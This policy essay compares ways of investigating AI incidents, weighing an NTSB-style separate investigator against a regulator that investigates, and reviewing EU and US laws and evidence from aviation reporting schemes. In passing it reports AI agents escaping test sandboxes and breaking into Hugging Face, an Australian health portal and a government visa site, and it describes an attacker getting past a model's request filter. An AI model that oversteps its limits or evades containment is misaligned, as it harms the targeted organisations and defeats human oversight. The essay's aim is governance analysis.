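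In June 1972, while the NTSB was still part of the Department of Transportation, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, but the crew managed to land. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require changes to the door, but the FAA settled for voluntary fixes by the manufacturer. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The Independent Safety Board Act became law ten months later, and the NTSB left the department on 1 April 1975.

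Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1974 so that it would no longer rely on a department whose agencies it had to criticise. Independence would not have saved the second DC-10. The NTSB had found the fault in 1972 and told the FAA, even while it was still inside the department. It lacked the power to order the repair, and Congress did not give it that power in 1974 either. The history is good evidence of why Americans came to distrust self-investigation, but much weaker evidence that separation made flying safer, because aircraft, rules and air traffic control were all improving over the same decades.

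### From algorithms to AI agents

The idea of copying this arrangement for software is about ten years old. In a 2016 article and a 2017 lecture at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board to provide independent oversight of important algorithms. Shneiderman wanted experts to review plans before a system was built, monitor it in use and analyse its failures. The proposal did not set a threshold for opening an inquiry or list legal powers in detail. It also combined tasks that aviation had taken decades to separate, so a board that had reviewed a system's design would be judging its own work when the system failed.

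Winfield and colleagues developed the method further for robots used among the public. Their main example is an imaginary care robot that fails to call for help when an elderly woman collapses. They wrote that her family would currently depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why. They proposed both recording technology and a process for investigators to establish what happened, why it happened and what has to change. They also counted psychological harm, such as a user coming to believe that a robot cares about them, so many kinds of event could trigger an investigation. Somebody would first have to hear about the event, however. Winfield and colleagues knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg only because the national press had covered it. They compared social robotics without accident investigation to aviation without it, but at the end of the paper they left open who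 should investigate real cases.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, seems to be the first detailed American proposal to combine an investigating agency with a reporting system. Dixon and Frase started from the poor state of the data. By September 2023, the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents, and it and its main rival classified harms in incompatible ways. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) later drew an explicit contrast with aviation, describing NTSB records as the product of specialist investigations and AI databases as collections of what the media had already published.

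Dixon and Frase wanted to require organisations by law to report certain incidents and to let anyone else report voluntarily. An independent board would look for the root cause of each "significant" incident and recommend changes. In their summary of the plan, they do not define "significant" or specify whether the board could demand evidence. They also did not choose which incidents organisations would have to report, leaving that to later work.

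Arnold and Llerena arrived at their proposal in stages. In July 2026, they called for better information-sharing requirements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not reveal that its agents were responsible until five days later. LawAI reports that at a panel on failures to contain AI agents, Arnold called for mandatory reporting "with the ability to investigate serious incidents". By September, the two were asking for a new federal body.

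Their proposal is the most specific of these about powers. According to Common Dreams, the body could compel documents and testimony, would have the staff to examine the AI systems involved, and could bring in outside experts such as METR. The proposal also includes protections for developers. An investigation would open only upon "clear triggers" and stay limited to the incident, the law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not face several inquiries at once.

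The passages that Common Dreams quotes do not define the triggers or specify whether companies would have to respond to the body's recommendations. They also leave unclear whether an engineer's testimony could reach people with the power to punish, which protecting a company's secrets would not necessarily prevent. If "bound to the incident" were read strictly, the investigation would lose much of the benefit claimed for breadth, as the inquiry at OpenAI did under its terms.

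Triggers are hard to write. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that only the last of these might plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack. A definition based on results would also leave out most near misses.

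Aviation deals with this partly by giving investigators discretion. In July 2013 a fire started in an empty, parked Boeing 787 at Heathrow. The event did not meet the international definition of an accident or a serious incident, but the AAIB's chief inspector used a legal power to investigate anyway. An AI investigator with the same discretion could take up an unusual case before anyone was hurt. Companies would be less certain when to expect an investigation, which is presumably why Arnold and Llerena offered them clear triggers.

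### The European version

The AI Act leaves the first investigation to the company that provides the high-risk system. Under Article 73, according to the law firm Freshfields, the company must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must then investigate without delay, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This last requirement helps preserve evidence that any investigator would want.

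The reports go to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and provider accountability among the purposes of reporting. Wei and Heim found that these two goals tend to require opposite designs. For the most powerful general-purpose models, companies report to the Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker protection than a safe harbour, because the regulator can still follow up on the report.

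The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis would change this by applying aviation's principles to the Act, as he sets out in *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act* (2026). Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises the two main proposals as separating reporting from liability and setting up independent investigation authorities. Ansari also argues for keeping operators, regulators and investigators in different institutions, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The aviation history above is not enough to establish that claim, though the row over the 1935 crash is an example of politicisation.

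Applying the aviation model to AI also raises the question of which country should investigate. By international convention, the country where an aircraft crashes investigates. If the crash was not clearly in any country's territory, the aircraft's country of registration does. An AI agent can run on servers in one country, be operated by a company based in another, and cause damage in a third.

### Independent of whom?

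People who ask for an "independent" AI investigation often mean only that the company should not run it. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation with help from outside auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) asked Congress to investigate instead. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release. These are all complaints about OpenAI's control, not arguments for separating the investigator from the regulator.

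Borrowing from aviation also leaves open which kind of agency should investigate. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework from the Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, that would give states a standard way to investigate AI incidents. Its designers wrote it for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which also negotiates temporary relief from state rules with AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named both the FAA and the NTSB as models worth copying, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026).

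| Proposal | Independent of AI companies? | Independent of the regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition letter (MacKenzie) | Yes | Not asked for; the administration would investigate |
| Public Citizen | Yes | Not the issue; Congress would investigate |
| Aspen framework (StateScoop) | Yes | No; it is for a state AI office |
| Dixon and Frase | Yes | Unclear |
| Arnold and Llerena (Common Dreams) | Yes | Implied by the NTSB model |
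| Chatzipanagiotis (Ansari) | Yes | Yes |

The entry for Dixon and Frase is uncertain because their use of "independent" doesn't rule out a regulator. They want companies to report to an "independent external entity", and their examples include any government agency. Their investigating board may be separate from the regulator, since they took the idea from transport, but the word "independent" alone does not establish that. Arnold and Llerena's proposal would similarly allow Congress to place their body inside a new AI regulator, with every power they list but without the separation that the 1974 Act required.

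The Trump administration has so far worked on incident reporting. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website after a practice copy of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded. The task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm, then put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of designing the process for companies to alert federal officials. These steps would get information from companies sooner, but they leave open who would investigate an incident in which the government itself had a part.

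## The case for letting the regulator investigate

An investigator who can only make recommendations depends on someone else to act on them. After the Washington collision, most of the NTSB's recommendations went to the FAA, and the NTSB judged a third of the FAA's responses unacceptable. People who would leave investigation to the regulator want to avoid this problem, since an agency that can both find a fault and order the repair doesn't have to persuade anyone else.

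### Finding the fault and ordering the repair

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, writes their safety rules and investigates incidents at them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives two examples of accidents that changed those rules. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the NRC began a research programme on fire safety, which led to new rules in 1980. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, it put at least two of its own staff in every plant and began calculating the probability of particular failures. Plant owners could not refuse these changes, whereas the recipient of a National Transportation Safety Board recommendation can refuse it.

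Still, the Browns Ferry rules took five years. An agency that both investigates and regulates can quickly order one company to make a change, but a rule for a whole industry usually needs public consultation, whoever found the fault. The DC-10 cargo door is also weaker evidence for combining the two roles than it seems, because the FAA knew what the NTSB had found and could have ordered the repair. A combined agency might have trusted its own investigators more, or it might have settled for the same voluntary fix.

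The argument about expertise is probably stronger for AI than for aviation. Few people can work out why a model behaved as it did, and AI companies compete to hire them. A regulator and a separate investigator would recruit from the same small pool, and the people writing the rules would learn what the investigators found second-hand. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that governing AI agents well takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments already struggle to provide. They studied the EU's AI Act, which splits enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and they think this split could delay action. A separate investigator would divide responsibility further.

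Many governments have so far put their AI specialists in bodies that cannot act on what they find. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found this to be true of almost every body that evaluates AI in the jurisdictions it studied, which include the EU and have no leading AI developer of their own.

A regulator can also stop something dangerous while the inquiry is under way. The NTSB had to ask the FAA to close the helicopter route in Washington, and an attack by AI agents may leave less time for such a request, since the one on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. But the FAA did close the route, so the need for speed is a good argument for having an AI regulator with emergency powers and a much weaker one for making that regulator the investigator.

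To the people harmed, a blame-free report can look like a way of letting a company avoid responsibility. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, who expected that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did, investigators would have named a culprit and an indictment or sanctions would eventually have followed. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" in a letter about a planned Senate investigation, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A regulator that investigates can establish what a company did and fine it in the same decision, which also gives other companies a reason to be careful.

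Separating investigation from regulation doesn't rule out punishment, but two sets of people may have to do the same work. With transcripts as long as the ones at OpenAI, that would waste considerable effort.

### A single agency for AI

Alejandro Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has worked out how one agency could hold all these powers over advanced AI. The proposal covers only extreme threats to national security, such as attacks on the electricity grid, help with biological weapons, or a system that escapes human control. It runs as follows:

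1. Before releasing a system, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk of this kind.
2. Any event that weakens a claim in that document counts as an incident, and the developer must tell the agency within 24 hours of discovering it.
3. The agency coordinates whatever is necessary to contain the danger.
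4. It may then investigate the cause, with access to the developer's records, extensive access to the model and some access to its internal workings.
5. It may order changes at every relevant developer, including those that had no incident.

Ortega calls the orders in the last step recommendations, but developers would have no right to refuse them.

The definition of an incident is the cleverest part. Staff would check an event against claims the company had already written down, rather than guess whether it could plausibly have led to a disaster. A near miss would count if it cast doubt on one of those claims. The weakness is that a company could reduce its reporting by claiming as little as possible. To prevent this, Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release to make sure it contains at least the broad claims.

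In Ortega's worked example, an attacker uses a model to write deceptive emails aimed at employees of an electricity grid. The developer notifies the agency six hours after finding out, and the agency warns the grid and passes details of the attacker to the police. Twenty days later, after the danger has passed, the investigators obtain the full logs and discover that the attacker had found a new way past the filter that screens requests. They vary the input to see which parts defeated the filter. If a developer's national security case had ignored this kind of email, the agency then orders that developer to cover it and to test future systems against similar inputs.

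In this example, nobody has to wait for a second body to accept the findings. But containment and investigation are nearly three weeks apart, so different agencies could do them without much loss. Ortega also leaves open whether a government agency would have the technical ability to investigate, and the whole argument depends on that. The scheme would probably also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because it covers only systems already available to the public, and that attack came from an internal test. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

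### The NTSB as a precedent

Ortega defends each part of the scheme by pointing to something similar in nuclear power, aviation or dangerous biological research. In aviation, Ortega cites the NTSB for the power to investigate and the FAA for the power to compel changes because, as Ortega acknowledges, the NTSB has no regulatory powers.

This shows only that both powers exist in American aviation, which nobody disputes. Separate precedents can justify each power, but they don't justify giving both to one agency, which Congress decided against in 1974. The NRC is the relevant precedent for combining them, and Ortega's case would be stronger if it relied on the NRC and left out the NTSB.

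The two aviation rules that Ortega cites don't help much either. The FAA required stronger cockpit doors within months of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the danger was obvious without an accident investigator. In 2013 it raised the minimum flight time for airline co-pilots from 190 hours to 1,500, but that was four years after the Colgan Air crash that prompted the change, and Congress had ordered it to act.

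### What European law requires

The EU already gives its AI regulators some of these powers. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the company investigates first when a high-risk system, such as one used in education or the courts, causes a serious incident. The regulator's first explanation therefore comes from the company whose system failed. But within seven days of receiving the company's report, the national authority must take appropriate measures, which can include having the system withdrawn or recalled.

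The rules for the most powerful general-purpose models are closer to Ortega's scheme. Their developers must report serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay. Through that office, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint outside experts to do so, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. One regulator therefore receives the report, can examine the model and can order a remedy, but the Act does not require it to establish the cause of every incident.

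Amendments in 2026 postponed much of the rest. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the obligations for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Since Article 73 covers high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before then.

Companies may also keep a good deal to themselves. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the AI Act with California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, by Gomez and others, which found three gaps:

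- Companies have no duty to report near misses.
- Nothing adds together related incidents that are each too small to report.
- Nobody can escalate an incident on the ground that the harm would be irreversible.

The second gap could hide cases like Anthropic's four break-ins of 2026, each of which might have looked like an isolated mistake in setting up a test.

### Why California received no report

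Under California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law gives neither office the job of finding out why an incident happened.

By KQED's reading of the law, the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be in any such report. The duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law leaves out the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. KQED quotes no state official who has ruled on this, but its reading fits what happened, since agents broke into another company and nobody was killed or hurt. Even if the attack had been reported to the state, the report would not have gone to the public.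 KQED also points out that neither California nor Washington can tell how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to mention it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED he still thinks the law is strong but that the work isn't finished. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's first attempt, then signed SB 53 after lawmakers softened it under pressure from industry. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more AI safety laws. According to LaCasse, one will have a state agency designate independent organisations to assess new models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither law is designed to find out why a particular incident happened.

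Low reporting thresholds matter more here than the choice of investigator. An agency with all the powers Ortega wants could not have investigated an incident it never heard about, and Hugging Face learned of this one only because its own staff caught the intrusion.

### The bills in Congress

Two federal bills from the summer of 2026 would require more reports, and they treat those reports in nearly opposite ways.

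The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a bill that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, would give developers seven days to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. They would have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators or get into systems without permission, as well as thefts of a model and the discovery of certain dangerous capabilities. Near misses would count if only luck or someone outside the company prevented a serious risk. The bill exempts behaviour that a test was designed solely to bring out. But OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking within set limits, so the model's breaking out of them would probably have been reportable.

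The bill would then create a safe harbour for reports inside the Commerce Department, without a separate investigator. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer, and no federal, state or local authority could use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. The protection would still apply if Commerce shared the information with another agency, including the police. A developer could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for failing to report, but could not be penalised for what it reported unless someone established the same facts independently.

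It also gives up much of the advantage of combined powers. Suppose a report explained which safeguard had failed. Commerce could not use it to regulate that company, but another clause allows officials to use reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" risks to public safety. An order to repair the safeguard would seem to both regulate the company and prevent such a risk. Courts might have to decide which clause applies, and until they did, a cautious company's lawyers would probably assume that reports could be used against it.

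The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model would be reportable even if nobody is harmed, so the attack on Hugging Face would very likely qualify, although the bill does not define loss of control. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive the reports, write the minimum requirements for companies' safety plans, and license the private organisations that assess the largest developers.

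The reports would be confidential, but state attorneys general could choose to receive them and could also sue companies for breaking the bill's transparency and reporting rules. A company's lawyers would therefore draft every report knowing that its readers might sue the company.

The bill also contains the emergency power that supporters of a strong regulator want. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, even one used only inside the company that developed it, if the Secretary found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked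 for one. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

The bill lacks an investigator. The Under Secretary must review each report from a developer, but has no power to subpoena documents or witnesses to establish why the incident happened. From 2028 Congress would get an annual summary with the companies' names removed. That is much less than the NTSB must publish about a single accident, and it would not show the public that anyone had been responsible for an incident.

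| Law or proposal | Report goes to | Deadline | Is harm necessary? | Who must find the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National enforcement authority | 15 days, less for the gravest | Yes | The company |
| SB 53 (KQED) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yes, in most cases | Nobody named |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | No | Nobody named |
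| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours | Not for loss of control | Nobody named |
| Ortega's proposal | One government agency | 24 hours | No | The agency, if it chooses to investigate |

Two other House bills are at opposite extremes. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). H.R. 9333 would set up voluntary reporting of AI flaws through the government's standards institute and, according to a summary by Quiver Quantitative, contains no penalties.

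None of these bills was close to becoming law in the autumn. The House sent Moran's bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026), and the FRONTIER Act is pending before the same committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A day earlier, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, had called the chance of action before the November elections essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

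If the FRONTIER Act passed in its present form, it would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties at this level. Trahan's office names California's SB 53 as one of the laws the bill is aimed at. California would have a stronger federal reporting rule in place of its own weak one, but it would still have no investigator.

### Three months without notice in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

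This is a strong argument for a duty to notify backed by penalties, since goodwill evidently wasn't enough. For three months, the officials responsible for the portal could not examine their own systems with the breach in mind or decide whether to tell patients.

The need for an enforceable duty is a weaker argument for making the regulator the investigator, because a separate investigator can also be backed by one, as the NTSB is. The two American bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, might not have helped Australia much anyway, because both direct reports to American officials and their reporting clauses don't require anyone to warn the victim or a foreign government.

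### When the regulator has to judge itself

The main objection to letting the regulator investigate is that the regulator may be part of the cause. For example, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which writes and enforces federal mine safety rules, had inspected the mine repeatedly before the explosion and then led the federal investigation.

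MSHA rightly blamed the mine's operator, which had let explosive coal dust build up and had concealed hazards from inspectors. The agency imposed $10.8 million in penalties, then the largest in its history. This was an effective use of its combined powers, and the public saw someone held responsible.

MSHA then conducted an internal review, which found serious failures of enforcement at the mine but no evidence that they had caused the explosion. At the labour secretary's request, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a research agency in a different department, also assembled an outside panel. The panel concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. Both reviews found that inspectors had missed things, but they disagreed about whether this had contributed to the explosion, the question on which MSHA had the most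 to lose.

One case doesn't prove that regulators always judge themselves leniently, and the two conclusions don't strictly contradict each other. But an AI regulator could easily end up in the same position. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may license an assessor only after finding its methods adequate to ensure that the models it assesses are safe enough. If one of those models then caused a disaster, honest investigators would have to ask whether the Under Secretary should have granted the licence.

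Defenders of combined powers reply that a separate unit inside the regulator can ask such questions, as the NRC's inspector general has done. In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February. The inspector general concluded that the NRC had made that decision largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown, which is as harsh a finding as one would expect from an outside body.

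The inspector general works inside the NRC, but the president makes the appointment, the Senate confirms it, and the NRC's commissioners cannot dismiss whoever holds the post. MSHA's reviewers, by contrast, were employees of the agency they were reviewing. An internal unit can therefore be enough if its head has this kind of protection, but the FRONTIER Act does not provide for such a unit. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Act's Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and anyone investigating incidents in that office would work for the official whose licences and rules might be at fault.

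## Whether protection from blame makes people candid

The case for a separate investigator rests partly on the idea that people speak more openly when they are protected from blame. The evidence is fairly good for pilots and air traffic controllers describing events that hurt nobody, much weaker for accidents, and weakest for companies.

### When it pays to tell

Suppose an AI company discovers that one of its agents has broken into another firm's systems, and nobody else knows. If it tells the regulator, it will pay a $15 million penalty. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the regulator will find out anyway and impose a $50 million penalty. The expected penalty for staying silent is therefore 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million, so a company that cares only about money will say nothing.

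Under a complete safe harbour, reporting a break-in costs the company nothing, so it reports. But the safe harbour also affects the company's earlier decision whether to spend $6 million on a safeguard that would have prevented the break-in. The safeguard was worth buying when a break-in would cost the company $10 million. With the safe harbour, the company faces no penalties for a break-in, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

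| Rule | Cost of telling | Expected cost of silence | What the company does | Is the safeguard worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $15m | $10m | Stays silent | Yes |
| Complete safe harbour | $0 | $10m | Tells | No |
| Reduced penalty for telling | $9m | $10m | Tells | Yes |
| No safe harbour, but a 40% chance of discovery | $15m | $20m | Tells | Yes |

The third row comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994). *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* showed that the state can charge people who report themselves slightly less than they would expect to lose by staying silent. They then report, and they still have almost as much reason to avoid causing harm. The state also saves the cost of detecting them, and they face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one. In this model people report to the enforcement authority itself, so it does not require a separate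 investigator.

The model includes the benefit of finding out who caused harm but omits what other companies could learn from a report. If one company's report would prevent several incidents elsewhere, a larger penalty discount, or even complete immunity, might be worth some loss of deterrence. The right discount also depends on the chance that an unreported incident would be discovered, which nobody knows for AI.

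Lawsuits can defeat a safe harbour. Suppose that news of the break-in would also cost the company $20 million in damages and lost customers. Staying silent now has an expected cost of $14 million (0.2 × $70 million), while reporting costs $20 million even if the regulator imposes no penalty. To persuade this company to report, the law would have to keep the report secret or out of court.

### What the law protects

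American law mainly protects the investigator's conclusions. The Chemical Safety Board's statute keeps the Board's conclusions, findings and recommendations out of damages suits, and the NTSB's statute does much the same for its reports. This keeps investigators out of arguments about compensation, but it gives witnesses little reason to talk, because they worry about how their own statements will be used.

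International rules give witnesses more protection. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, countries must not release witness statements or cockpit recordings for any purpose except the investigation. A designated authority can make an exception if it decides that the benefit outweighs the damage to this and future investigations. EU Regulation 996/2010 made similar protection binding in Europe. Winfield and colleagues describe European investigators' evidence as usable only for safety. That is the default, but a judge can still order disclosure. The NTSB, the usual model for a separate AI investigator, is more open and normally publishes interview transcripts or summaries in its public file.

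A safe harbour for individuals, usually called immunity, is the protection that most helps a person deciding whether to speak, but the best-known schemes exclude accidents. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation. When a report describes an accident, NASA sends it to the NTSB with the name still attached, and under the system's original procedures it also sent a copy to the FAA. So most of the evidence that immunity makes people candid comes from minor events and near misses, while a separate investigator would spend much of its time on more serious events.

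### Denmark's change of law

In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation regulator to reveal what pilots and others had told it in safety reports. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors. Denmark's accident investigators also stopped giving the regulator additional information.

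Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. It required pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report safety problems, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose the reports, and barred prosecution based on them. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), immunity requires reporting within 72 hours and does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who fails to report can be fined.

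Reports of problems in flight rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the system's first year, up from 15 the year before. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) gives a like-for-like comparison, in which reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the 980 reports were evidently about kinds of events that controllers had not reported before.

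Tripling is still a large increase, but immunity was only one of the changes. Reporting became compulsory on the day immunity took effect. The air traffic control company also briefed its controllers at length, set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, and began telling people what had come of their reports. In addition, the scare of 1997 had already reduced reporting before these changes. If pilots' reports were still at half their 1996 level in 2001, a 75% rise would have left them slightly below that level.

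The drop in 1998 may be the clearer evidence, because Christensen mentions no other change at the time. It suggests that people feared publicity, which is not quite the same as fearing punishment.

Denmark also has some evidence on safety itself. In autumn 2002, the regulator ran a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. Reported incursions by private flyers rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The campaign probably encouraged reporting at first. The later fall could mean safer flying or fading interest in reporting, but total reports averaged about 3,700 a year across the first five and a half years, so safer flying seems somewhat more likely. Christensen traced the problem mostly to one airport with a complicated layout.

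### NASA as go-between

The American history is longer and includes a change in who received the reports. From 1968 the FAA promised not to punish anyone involved in a reported near mid-air collision. It explained in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) that people had been keeping quiet for fear of enforcement. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) says that reports fell dramatically once the FAA withdrew the immunity, and that the scheme became useless. Eisenbraun dates the withdrawal to about a year after the scheme began, but the FAA's 1972 circular shows that the immunity lasted four years, until the end of 1971. Pilots' groups also came to believe that the FAA had manipulated or left out some of their data.

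The FAA again offered to waive punishment in 1975, after an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia and 92 people died. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a system, "you cannot be the recipient of the information".

So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's system opened in April 1976. Its staff telephone some reporters for details, then remove anything that identifies the reporter from each report. They aimed to remove it within 72 hours. By 1979 NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, when the system's designers had expected 2,000, and it had not breached anyone's confidentiality.

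This is the best evidence that separation itself makes people more candid, since the FAA had offered to waive punishment both times. It isn't conclusive, because separation wasn't the only change. A senior FAA official had insisted on strengthening the immunity. The main pilots' and controllers' organisations, which had mostly opposed the old system, agreed to recommend the new one after the FAA removed airlines' names and aircraft models from the data.

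Langhorne Bond, who then ran the FAA, told Congress that the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 and that immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the system, replied that 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. He found shortcomings in the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40%.

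Bond wanted to end the immunity but settled for narrowing it in 1979. It had covered everyone involved in a reported event, but now it covered only the person who reported, and only if the FAA had not previously found that person in violation. The FAA could still record a violation by someone the immunity covered, but not impose a penalty. Reporting did not collapse, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) describes growth from about 3,000 reports a year in the early days to 32,000. More people were flying and more had heard of the system, so the narrowing may have deterred some reports even though the total rose. But broad immunity was clearly not essential to keep people reporting. According to Dyer, in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*, a pilot can now use the immunity only once every five years.

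Protecting people from blame for honest mistakes probably weakens deterrence only a little, because people do not choose to make them. The psychologist James Reason writes in the foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide that aviation organisations which have tried to separate culpable actions from blameless ones judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. Reason also criticises "no-blame" schemes for failing to confront people who knowingly take risks. A company that saves time by releasing a model without a safeguard is more like those people than like a pilot who misreads a dial.

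More than 11,000 of the first 16,000 reports to NASA involved human error, and a NASA official said that reporters often admitted mistakes they had told nobody else about. Bond answered that in six out of ten of the human-error incidents the report came from an observer or third party, and that his regional directors had learnt nothing significant from the system. However, the FAA had changed at least one procedure after an alert from NASA. Two pilots had reported that controllers at Las Vegas assigned them an altitude of 3,500 feet where the safe minimum was 4,800.

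### More reports are not the same as more safety

Nearly all of these studies count reports. Dekker and Laursen, in a patient safety magazine, note that every system that moved to confidentiality saw a huge increase in willingness to report, "as measured by the number of reports received". That number could rise because people are more open, because they have more to report, or because someone has redesigned the reporting form.

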